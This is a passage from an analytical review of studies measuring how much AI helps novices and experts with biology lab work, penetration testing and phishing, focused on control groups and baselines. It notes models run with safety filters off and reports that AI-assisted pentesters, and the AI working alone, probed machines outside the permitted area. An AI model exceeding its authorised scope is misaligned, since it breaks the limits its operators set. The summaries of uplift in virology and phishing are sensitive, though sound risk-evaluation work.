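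Choosing tasks because the control group fails at them would make uplift easier to detect, but would also exaggerate it. The results would show how much AI helps where the internet is least useful, whereas a real project also includes steps that people can manage with a search engine. Researchers could use such tasks to learn how AI helps, but they shouldn't treat the resulting ratio as typical.

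The tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues were instead too hard for nearly everyone. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, could spend up to 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone and without instructions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. All of them could use websites, videos and scientific papers, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

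The main result, that 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6 per cent without it, rests on nine people. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
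|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive over several generations. The AI group succeeded at this about six days earlier, but its 14-point lead narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The lead met that standard among participants who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

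Because so few people had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models most likely helped a little. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

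The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual success rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A control group's belief that it needed AI is therefore poor evidence of uplift, and the opinion of the biologists in Anthropic's crop exercise may be poor evidence too.

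### The computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues in a study published the same month, February 2026. The team came from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and several universities. In their study, 57 beginners answered questions and completed programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and programming experience, and each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

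The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group could use ordinary internet search but not AI summaries.

The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an otherwise careful comparison of this study with the laboratory trial, repeats the misreading when it describes beginners with AI as "roughly 4x more accurate". The statistical uncertainty matters more than this mistake, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which would put accuracy with AI between about 12 and 27 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than twice the accuracy of the internet-only group.

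AI helped on seven of the eight tests, sometimes by a lot. On questions about human pathogens, participants averaged 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it. The scoring may have inflated this ratio, because on some tests participants got credit for a question only if they marked every statement in it correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time on a question with four true-or-false statements and much less often on longer ones, so the internet-only group may sometimes have done little better than guessing. Participants with AI still did better under partial-credit scoring, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole difference.

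Pay may also have weakened the control group. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to think that nobody cheated by using AI. But it also gave participants little incentive to keep searching when a question was hard, and an actual attacker might be much more persistent. Control participants' scores barely improved when they spent more time on a question.

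The exception was Long-Form Virology, a test of expert-level virology design, where the control group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent. This difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants only had to understand the right source and didn't have to find it.

If this explanation is right, one well-chosen document was enough to remove the advantage of AI, which suggests that much of AI's help on other tasks was in finding the right information. A librarian or a biology student might provide the same help. But Zhang and colleagues didn't run the test without the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants, and some models refused to answer. To check the explanation, researchers would have to run all four combinations: with and without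 the paper, and with and without AI.

### Why the results differ

The two 2026 studies compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. The internet-only groups had similarly low success rates in both studies.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Time available | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
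| Main measure | Completing three linked tasks | Accuracy across many questions and tasks |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The most obvious difference is the task. A model can answer a written question, and a participant who copies a correct answer gets full credit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice by hand, recognise unhealthy cells and notice when the advice was wrong. The popularity of YouTube suggests that beginners often needed to see a technique rather than read about it.

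The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where the AI group had its clearest lead, but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but weren't much more likely to order the right ones.

Measuring success at three tasks in a row, rather than at each one separately, can make the benefit of AI look larger. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 50 to 60 per cent. The chance of completing all three then rises from 12.5 to 21.6 per cent, so a ratio of 1.2 for each task becomes 1.7 for the whole sequence. But few people finish the sequence, so chance has a large effect on the result. And if AI doesn't help with one difficult task, as seems to have happened with cloning, its benefit on the others may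 not show up in the final count.

This is a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails, a study can't distinguish someone who almost succeeded from someone who never got started. In the laboratory trial, each person contributed only one yes-or-no result for the core sequence, so a 6.6 per cent success rate meant five people. The ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions each worked through many of them over two months, so a 5 per cent success rate left enough correct answers to compare.

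The choice of models explains less, because both studies took place around mid-2025 and used many of the same models. If anything, the laboratory group had an advantage, since its models had no safety filters and it received newer ones during the trial. Model progress matters much more when comparing these studies with those from 2024, which tested GPT-4 and other models of that time.

*From Protocol to Pipette* points out that neither study covers a beginner who designs a procedure with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The computer-based result would then be more relevant, because the beginner wouldn't need hands-on skill. But the comparison group should have the same staff or laboratory. Trained staff might correct a beginner's mistakes whether they came from a chatbot or a search engine, which would reduce the benefit of AI. The staff might also refuse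 to do the work.

### What the internet-only group lacked

An internet-only control is weaker than it sounds because most of these trials also barred help from other people. Hong and colleagues let the control group read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. Participants received no instruction except safety training and weren't allowed to study the tasks between sessions. The AI group worked under the same rules but could ask questions about their own experiments and get answers. The trial therefore measured the combined benefit of better information and being able to ask for help. A tutor, an experienced friend or a paid consultant could also provide that help.

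Matt Weir's objection to the PassGAN paper applies to these trials too, because none of them had a group with the internet and a human tutor, or a group that took a practical course first.

The Los Alamos study came closest to comparing AI with human help, though not by design. A biologist gave brief guidance to participants who couldn't continue, and they could then try again. The control group's successes rose from one to two or three after this (the paper's figures conflict), while the AI group had three on its first attempt. Five people are far too few to settle anything, and practice may have helped as much as the advice. But the result is consistent with a little human help making up much of the difference between the groups.

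Researchers have good reason to leave such help out. Hong and colleagues wanted to study a beginner with no outside assistance. A person planning an attack also has a strong reason to avoid experts, who might ask questions or call the police. A chatbot may seem safer to ask and is available at any hour. For someone who works alone in secret, the internet may be the best alternative to AI.

The argument is weaker for general laboratory skills. Students learn cell culture and molecular cloning for ordinary reasons, so taking a course in them needn't reveal bad intentions. Secrecy matters much more for the few steps specific to a weapon. A strong baseline for a patient beginner would therefore include a practical course, and a baseline for a group with money would also include trained staff.

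All the trials also left out some of the work an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, so neither group had to obtain them. Anthropic's trials covered planning but not carrying out the plan. The results therefore don't show how much AI would help with the missing steps, or how it would compare with a search engine there.

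## Can a control group still be kept free of AI?

The biology trials gave their control groups the internet but no AI, and the ordinary internet now includes AI. Researchers call it contamination when the control group uses AI, whether deliberately or through tools with AI built in. Contamination makes AI look less useful than it is. But strict rules to keep AI out change how people behave, and some people will no longer agree to work without it.

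### How AI gets in

Contamination is less of a problem in drug trials. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients who don't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot.

Participants can also use AI without meaning to. Google shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results, and other familiar sites and programs have built-in AI assistants. Hong and colleagues had to block Reddit's AI feature, Reddit Answers, as well as the better-known chatbots.

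AI-written web pages are harder to keep out than chatbots, because a filter can block a chatbot's address but can't reliably recognise an article that a model wrote. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control participants may come across such pages. They probably distort a trial less than a chatbot would, since a page can't answer questions about the reader's own experiment.

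Other participants break the rules, sometimes because nobody explained them clearly. They may ask a chatbot for help in the evening, or hear what one told a friend in the AI group. Paskov and colleagues call the second case spillover. Both bring the control group's results closer to the AI group's.

### How much contamination shrinks the result

Suppose that people succeed at a rate of *p*₁ with AI and *p*₀ without it, and that a share *c* of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI. The control group's measured success rate is then

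(1 − *c*) × *p*₀ + *c* × *p*₁

and the measured difference between the groups is

(1 − *c*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If the true rates are 60 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without it, and a fifth of the control group uses AI, the control group scores 36 per cent. The measured difference is then 24 points instead of 30, a drop of a fifth. Detecting this smaller difference takes roughly 50 per cent more participants.

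The ratio can fall much further when few people succeed without AI. If 10 per cent of people succeed with AI and 1 per cent without it, AI makes success ten times as likely. But if a fifth of the control group uses AI, 2.8 per cent of that group will succeed and the ratio drops to 3.6. A company that uses a fivefold increase as its danger threshold, as Anthropic has, would then wrongly conclude that its model was below it.

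This kind of contamination can only shrink the measured benefit of AI, so it is a bigger worry when a study finds little or no uplift. Zhang and colleagues, who found a large effect, acknowledge that some control participants might have used AI outside the study's platform. If a tenth of the control answers had the full benefit of AI, true accuracy without AI was about 3.7 per cent rather than the reported 5 per cent, and AI multiplied accuracy by about 4.6 rather than 3.4.

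Hong and colleagues found little uplift, so contamination could matter more in their study. Of their 76 control participants, four admitted using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. Even if all 11 had received the full benefit of AI, the measured differences would be too small by only about a seventh. Correcting for that would raise the AI group's lead in cell culture from 14 points to 16. Contamination therefore doesn't explain the weak result, unless many of the other 65 participants lied.

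Removing rule-breakers from the data can introduce a new bias. If the people who broke the rules were the ones who had got stuck, removing them leaves a control group of unusually able people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends first comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. As a secondary check, researchers can estimate the effect of actually using AI, most simply by dividing the measured difference between the groups by the gap in their rates of AI use. In the example above, everyone in the AI group and a fifth of the control group used AI, so the gap is 0.8, and dividing the measured 24 points by 0.8 gives the true 30. This works only if the rule-breakers gained as much from AI as other people did.

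### What the countermeasures cost

Researchers have several ways to keep AI out of a control group or detect its use, but most of these methods make the group less like real attackers.

| Measure | What it prevents or reveals | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied laptops and phones | AI use on personal devices during sessions | Attackers can use their own machines at any hour |
| Blocking on the device and the network | Chatbots and AI search summaries | Few people's ordinary internet has these gaps |
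| Monitoring | Breaches that participants don't report | People may search differently when they know someone is watching |
| Separate rooms or schedules | Sharing of AI answers between groups | Attackers who work together can share what they learn |
| Amnesty after the study | Breaches that monitoring missed | Almost none, but it depends on honesty |

Hong and colleagues used the strictest combination of measures. They supplied laptops and phones, blocked all the AI tools they knew of, recorded which sites and programs participants used, and kept the two groups in separate spaces. But they could not enforce their ban on studying at home.

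Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries, and gave each test a code name to make cheating harder. Their platform logged every request to its own models, but it couldn't detect someone using ChatGPT on a phone. This setup was closer to ordinary internet use, but it gave the researchers less evidence that the control group followed the rules.

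Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty, a period after the study when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. An amnesty takes little effort and doesn't change how anyone works during the study, but it requires researchers to promise in advance that participants who confess will still be paid.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for good results because real attackers are often highly motivated, but they note that a bonus also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Similarly, an eight-week trial gives people time to learn, as an attacker might, but gives the control group more chances to use a chatbot at home in the evenings.

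### When people know they are in the control group

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can take a placebo without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants always know whether they have AI.

This knowledge can bias the result in either direction. Control participants may feel cheated and try less (resentful demoralization), which makes the AI look more useful than it is. Or they may work harder to prove they can manage without it (compensatory rivalry), which makes the AI look less useful.

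Hong and colleagues' data show no sign that the control group gave up. Of the 76 people in the control group, 64 attended nearly every session, as did 64 of the 77 in the AI group. In the final week, people in the control group rated their own effort at 5.4 on average, compared with 5.1 in the AI group. Self-ratings are a crude measure, and recording how much time people spend working would be a better check.

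Expectations affect the AI group too, since people who believe they have a powerful assistant may attempt more. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should treat this as a bias or as part of using AI. In misuse studies, it makes sense to count this effect as uplift, because an attacker who keeps going because a chatbot encouraged them has gained something from it. The control group's disappointment is different because it comes from losing a random draw, which happens only in an experiment.

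### People who no longer want to work without AI

Someone who has relied on AI for years may also have become worse at working without it. Suppose a programmer could complete five of ten tasks before AI existed. After two years of relying on AI, the programmer completes eight with it but only three without it. A trial run today would measure an uplift of five tasks, although the programmer completes only three more than before AI existed.

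It is unknown whether participants in uplift studies have lost skills by relying on AI. The problem is probably small in laboratory trials with beginners, who have few laboratory skills to lose, though they may be out of practice at finding and reading sources for themselves. It could matter more for programmers and security staff who use AI every day.

Refusal to work without AI is better documented. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described it in a study of software developers. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, it began a second study with 57 developers. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

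More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

These choices probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the missing people and tasks were those likely to benefit most. If AI saves 18 hours on one task and nothing on nine others, and the developer holds back that one task, the study will find no saving. Among developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers the estimate very weak evidence and thinks the true benefit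 is probably larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance.

Misuse trials avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't hold any back. But people can still refuse to join. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who wouldn't accept random assignment, as a randomised trial must. If heavy AI users are the most likely to refuse, such a trial leaves out the people who might get the most from a model. METR is considering shorter, more intensive studies, possibly with higher pay. It also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, which would reduce the selective choice of tasks but might lead even more people to refuse.

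### Which studies still need a clean control group

A control group with no AI represents very few attackers in 2026. Anyone who uses an ordinary search engine will see AI summaries, even if they never open a chatbot. A cautious attacker might avoid commercial chatbots because the companies keep records, but could run a downloaded model instead. The exceptions are people who distrust AI or already have methods that work well enough without it.

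Some studies still need a control group without AI because they aren't meant to imitate today's attackers. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added in total must compare people who have AI with people who don't. If researchers compare each new model only with the one before, each increase in danger may look small even when the total is large. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by limiting the control group to "2023 level online resources", but this is hard because the web has changed since 2023.

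Comparisons between programs are much easier to keep free of AI. A password cracker or fuzzer released before chatbots contains no language model, and researchers can run the same version again years later. They only have to decide whether the person who configures it may use AI.

To measure a new model's marginal risk, a company needs a control group that can use the AI tools already available to the public. This group is more realistic, and people who dislike working without AI have less reason to refuse to take part. It is also easier to keep the group away from the model under test, because participants can't get that model at home until the company releases it. Rival companies may still release better models during the study, so researchers have to decide in advance whether both groups may use them.

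## How does AI help compare with skilled people?

For a beginner working alone, the realistic alternative to AI may be a search engine, but a criminal gang or an intelligence agency can employ skilled people. Researchers compare AI with skilled people in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

- **AI alone against an expert.** If the AI does as well, an attacker can get expert work without recruiting anyone, and can run many copies at once.
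- **A beginner with AI against an expert without it.** If the beginner keeps up, many more people can carry out attacks that used to require training.
- **An expert with AI against the same kind of expert without it.** A gain here means that groups which are already dangerous can do more, or do it faster.

An AI system can do well in one comparison and poorly in another. A system that performs as well as an expert may not help the expert at all, because it may find only what the expert would have found anyway. A system too unreliable to work alone may still help an expert a lot, since the expert will notice its mistakes.

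### Penetration testers with and without AI

The most detailed evidence on skilled people comes from *Beyond Automation*, the November 2026 study that paired 40 people by their penetration testing experience. Everyone spent eight hours attacking their own copy of the same simulated company network with the same standard toolkit. One person in each pair also had the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it didn't keep refusing authorised security work. In each group of 20, 13 people had long or extensive experience and only one was close to a beginner.

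Participants reported every weakness they could demonstrate. Two security experts rated the severity of each one, and it earned between one and eight points.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Mean number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
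| Tested machines outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 studies, so AI almost certainly helped these people on this network.

How much the AI helped is less clear. The assisted group's mean score was 2.5 times the unassisted group's, but its median was 4.3 times as high. The means are closer than the medians because one unassisted tester scored 158, nearly 30 per cent of the total for that group of 20. Without that person, the unassisted mean would have been about 20.

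That tester also beat every assisted participant and the AI working alone. An attacker who can hire only typical testers would gain a lot from this AI system, while one who already employs a tester that good might gain much less. The study can't show how much that tester would have gained from AI, because each participant worked either with it or without it.

In its solo run, the AI scored higher than the average assisted tester, but this doesn't show that people held it back. The score depends on the number and severity of weaknesses found, not on how far an attacker gets. Thirteen assisted testers reached the internal machines, where a company keeps most of what an attacker wants. The AI alone found 22 weaknesses in the internet-facing part of the network but never reached those machines.

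The AI system's failure to reach the internal network on its own is weaker evidence that human help matters than it seems, because the researchers report only one solo run. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed to reach it, so an AI system as capable as the average assisted tester would fail a single run about a third of the time. Ten or 20 solo runs would have given a much better comparison and cost far less than recruiting more people.

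The unassisted group found 16 weaknesses that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 came in through the same program. Two unassisted testers got in by a route that none of the assisted testers managed to use. Attackers who share a model may tend to try the same things, although a test of one model on one network can't establish this.

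The AI group also made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, compared with eight by the unassisted group. A real attacker has no permitted area, but indiscriminate probing makes an intruder easier to detect. The study didn't score stealth, so it may overstate how much AI would help against a well-defended company.

The same researchers surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Of these, 159 (95 per cent) had used tools based on language models for this work in the past year. Ninety per cent used such tools in more than a quarter of their projects. The respondents were volunteers from online security communities, nearly all in mainland China, so the exact figure may not hold for the whole profession.

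Even so, penetration testers who never use AI are probably unusual now. If relying on AI at work had left some of the unassisted group out of practice, the group's score of 26.75 is lower than it would have been before AI.

### AI agents against paid professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents working on their own. Both groups looked for weaknesses in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one language model directs several others working at the same time.

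One version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, which rewards both difficulty and severity. ARTEMIS was also second on severity alone, third on difficulty alone, and third on the number of valid reports.

The study's summary mentions this second place alongside a price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the ranking and the price belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second used several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. The $18 version used only OpenAI's GPT-5 and came seventh, and only six of its 11 reports were valid.

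The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 ranked seventh out of 15 when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in a research agent called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but the same model never refused in ARTEMIS. An evaluator who tried only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse than every professional.

Several features of the study make the human baseline weaker than an attacker's real alternative. An attacker could hire a team, and the ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses. According to an appendix, the researchers also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the best professionals had worked on this same network. If the ranked runs used that version, the agent's design drew on the work of someone it was ranked against.

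The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through activity they would normally have blocked. This helped both sides, but it means the ranking measures skill at finding weaknesses and not at avoiding detection, where a patient professional might have a larger lead.

The models in this study are from 2025 and are well out of date. Newer ones would probably rank higher, but evaluators can't simply add them to the table because the university has fixed the weaknesses the study found. A human baseline on a live network can therefore be used only once. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of such networks so that evaluators can keep the professionals' results and compare each new model with them.

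### Virology experts and later models

Researchers can reuse a written test more easily. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, experts have scored between 21 and 22 per cent, depending on the version. Recent models do far better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, which anyone can download, on the 107 questions that don't require an image. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on these questions. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent, Reflection's Beam scored 52 per cent, and at least six of the 13 scored more than 50 per cent.

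All 13 models also beat the expert reference scores on two related tests. They scored between 48 and 61 per cent on questions about dangerous human pathogens, compared with 31 per cent for the experts, and between 43 and 59 per cent on general molecular biology, compared with 33 per cent.

The experts had an advantage on these two tests because they answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered all of them. The models' lead over any single biologist is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores. But a state weapons programme could employ a specialist in each field, so the experts' scores in their own fields are the right baseline for that attacker.

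The virologists' score of 21 per cent is a fair baseline for answering these questions, but it greatly understates what they can do at work. The test gives no partial credit, so someone who judges five statements in a question correctly and one incorrectly scores zero on that question. In a laboratory, the same person could look at the cells, repeat a step or ask a colleague.

The results do show that someone who needs written troubleshooting advice no longer has to find a virologist to get an answer. The laboratory trials tested whether such a person could then carry out the advice, and found that AI had little effect.

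### Beginners with AI against experts

Few studies compare a beginner who has AI with an expert who doesn't. In the biology trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, beginners with AI slightly outscored experts on the virology test, but the test's weaknesses as a measure of expertise also limit this comparison.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student who had never taken part in a hacking contest. The student used an AI agent on five challenges from Austria's national competition. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the challenges the year before.

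The student, who was one of the two authors, was new to hacking but had about six years of experience running computer systems. The 29 others were unpaid volunteers who had to recall how long each challenge had taken. Only 31 per cent said they had no experience using AI in their work, and more than half used it for automation. The baseline was therefore a group of contestants of mixed ability, many of whom used AI, rather than experts working without it.

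Schachner and Wachter present the project as a case study of learning and sensibly don't test one person's results for statistical significance. The project can suggest how an AI agent helps a newcomer get started, but not whether a newcomer with AI can replace an expert. To test that, *Beyond Automation* could have added a third group of complete beginners with the same AI system, network and eight hours.

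### Phishing against generic and expert messages

A phishing email is meant to trick its recipient into doing something harmful, such as clicking a link. Researchers can send harmless versions and count the clicks. Several have compared AI-written messages both with generic ones, which resemble ordinary spam, and with messages an expert wrote for particular people.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to four groups. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a trial as part of a university's security training for 7,741 employees.

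| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, checked by a person | 56% | – |
| Written by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |

In the 2024 trial, AI-written messages got 4.5 times as many clicks as generic ones, but no more than the expert's. The comparison with generic messages is relevant to a criminal who would otherwise send spam, while the comparison with the expert is relevant to a group that already employs a skilled writer. For that group, the AI's main benefit would be lower cost. A 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same click rates.

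The tie with the expert is uncertain because each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The AI system researched every recipient and wrote each one a separate message, while the expert sent the whole group one message loosely suited to students and researchers. An expert who had also researched each person might have done better.

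An earlier trial with the same lead researcher, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), gives some reason to think so. According to Czybik and colleagues, messages from GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44 per cent in that trial, while human-designed ones reached 79. Between that trial and the 2024 one, the AI's rate rose by only 10 points while the human rate fell by 25, so most of the gap closed because the human messages did worse. Heiding and colleagues nonetheless describe the 2024 result as a significant improvement in AI. The trials used different people and messages, so the drop in the human rate is no evidence that experts lost their skill, but it shows how much a claim of "human-level" AI can depend on one human's effort.

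The 2026 trial used a more demanding human baseline. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual messages to 100 randomly chosen people, and had the same information about them as the AI system. These messages got 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI's. Even this baseline may be too low, because the researcher had only seven minutes per person, while Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to write each individual message by hand.

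The AI side was also weaker than it could have been, because Czybik and colleagues used open models small enough to run on their own hardware. Between the 2024 and 2026 trials, the AI changed from a leading commercial model to these small models, and the human expert went from sending everyone the same message to writing to each person individually. Both changes favour the human, and the trials can't show how much each one contributed.

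The advantage of AI personalisation over generic messages also shrinks when the comparison is limited to people with public information online. Czybik and colleagues sent generic messages to 600 such people, and about 6 per cent clicked. AI personalisation raised that rate by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers report that it "almost triples" the click rate, but that figure comes from a comparison in which most people who received a generic message had no public information online, while everyone who received a personalised one did.

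BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, suggests that the true effect is larger because the models were simple and the participants had been warned and trained. The point about the models is sound, but the employees who received generic or human-written messages had the same warning and training. Without these, click rates would probably have been higher in every group, and the AI's advantage could have been larger or smaller.

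The ranking reverses if each side has the same amount of time. The AI system needed about 45 seconds per message on one graphics processor, so it could write 80 messages in an hour, which should get about eight clicks. The researcher could write eight or nine, which should get about two. At these rates, the AI is the better choice for an attacker who wants any way into a large organisation, but the expert is better for one who must deceive a particular person.

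### Choosing, paying, timing and equipping experts

A human baseline is only as good as the conditions the humans worked under, and these varied widely.

| Study | Human baseline | Pay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ten security professionals | $2,000 each | About 10 hours over four days |
| *Beyond Automation* | 20 testers without AI | About $150 each | 8 hours |
| Czybik and colleagues | One senior researcher | Not a paid participant | 7 minutes per recipient |
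| Schachner and Wachter | 29 contest entrants | None | As they remembered it |

Skilled people differ so much that a study's result can depend on which few it recruits. In *Beyond Automation*, the best unassisted tester scored 12 times the median. If the study had recruited only 10 of its 20 unassisted testers, chosen at random, it would have had a 50% chance of missing that person, and might then have reported that AI beat every human.

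Evaluators therefore need evidence of skill before the test begins. *Beyond Automation* graded people by their CVs and project records. Lin and colleagues used a questionnaire, but it asked about professional certificates and published discoveries, which are harder to exaggerate than a self-rating. Neither study gave candidates a practical test first, which would have been the most direct check.

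Reporting only an average hides these differences. A well-funded attacker would try to recruit from the top of the range, so the best score and the spread are as useful as the mean. With only one expert, as in the 2026 phishing trial, nobody can tell whether another would have scored 15 per cent or 35.

**Paying.** The professionals in the ARTEMIS study earned roughly $200 an hour and those in *Beyond Automation* about $19, although wages differ between the United States and China. Both studies paid a fixed sum, so most participants had no financial reason to keep trying, as in the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio. Half the unassisted testers in *Beyond Automation* had no more than two valid findings after eight hours. This may reflect a difficult network, limited skill or limited effort, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

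Short tests tend to favour AI. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues, but the professionals in their study had about ten hours. They submitted new findings throughout, while Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours. With another week, the people would probably have moved further ahead of those two agents. ARTEMIS kept going for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten to match the humans.

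Giving both sides equal hours still doesn't equalize their effort, because ARTEMIS ran nearly three models at once on average, and sometimes eight. Comparing it with one person working for ten hours makes sense if the attacker is short of time, but giving each side the same budget would be fairer if the attacker is short of money.

Both penetration-testing studies gave people and AI the same type of machine with the same standard software. This is fair in one sense, but experts build up their own scripts and habits over the years, and they lose some of these on a borrowed machine. Letting them bring their own tools would make the baseline stronger but the study harder to repeat.

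The hardest decision now is whether to let experts use AI. *Beyond Automation* banned it for the unassisted group and recorded their screens. Lin and colleagues gave their professionals detailed rules about software and permitted actions, but none about AI assistants. If some professionals used one, ARTEMIS was competing partly with other AI, and its second place was a greater achievement than it appears. The study would also have partly measured whether an AI system working alone can beat a professional who uses AI, which is much closer to the choice that an attacker hiring testers in 2026 would face.

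## Which baselines do AI safety frameworks name?

AI companies also have to decide whether a baseline should include AI. They do so, often only in part, in their safety frameworks, which are public documents describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections the company would then add. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. A threshold that depends on how much the model helps an attacker needs a baseline.

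### What the companies wrote

Three of the four companies compared here revised their frameworks in 2026. Meta announced version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In a separate document about its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

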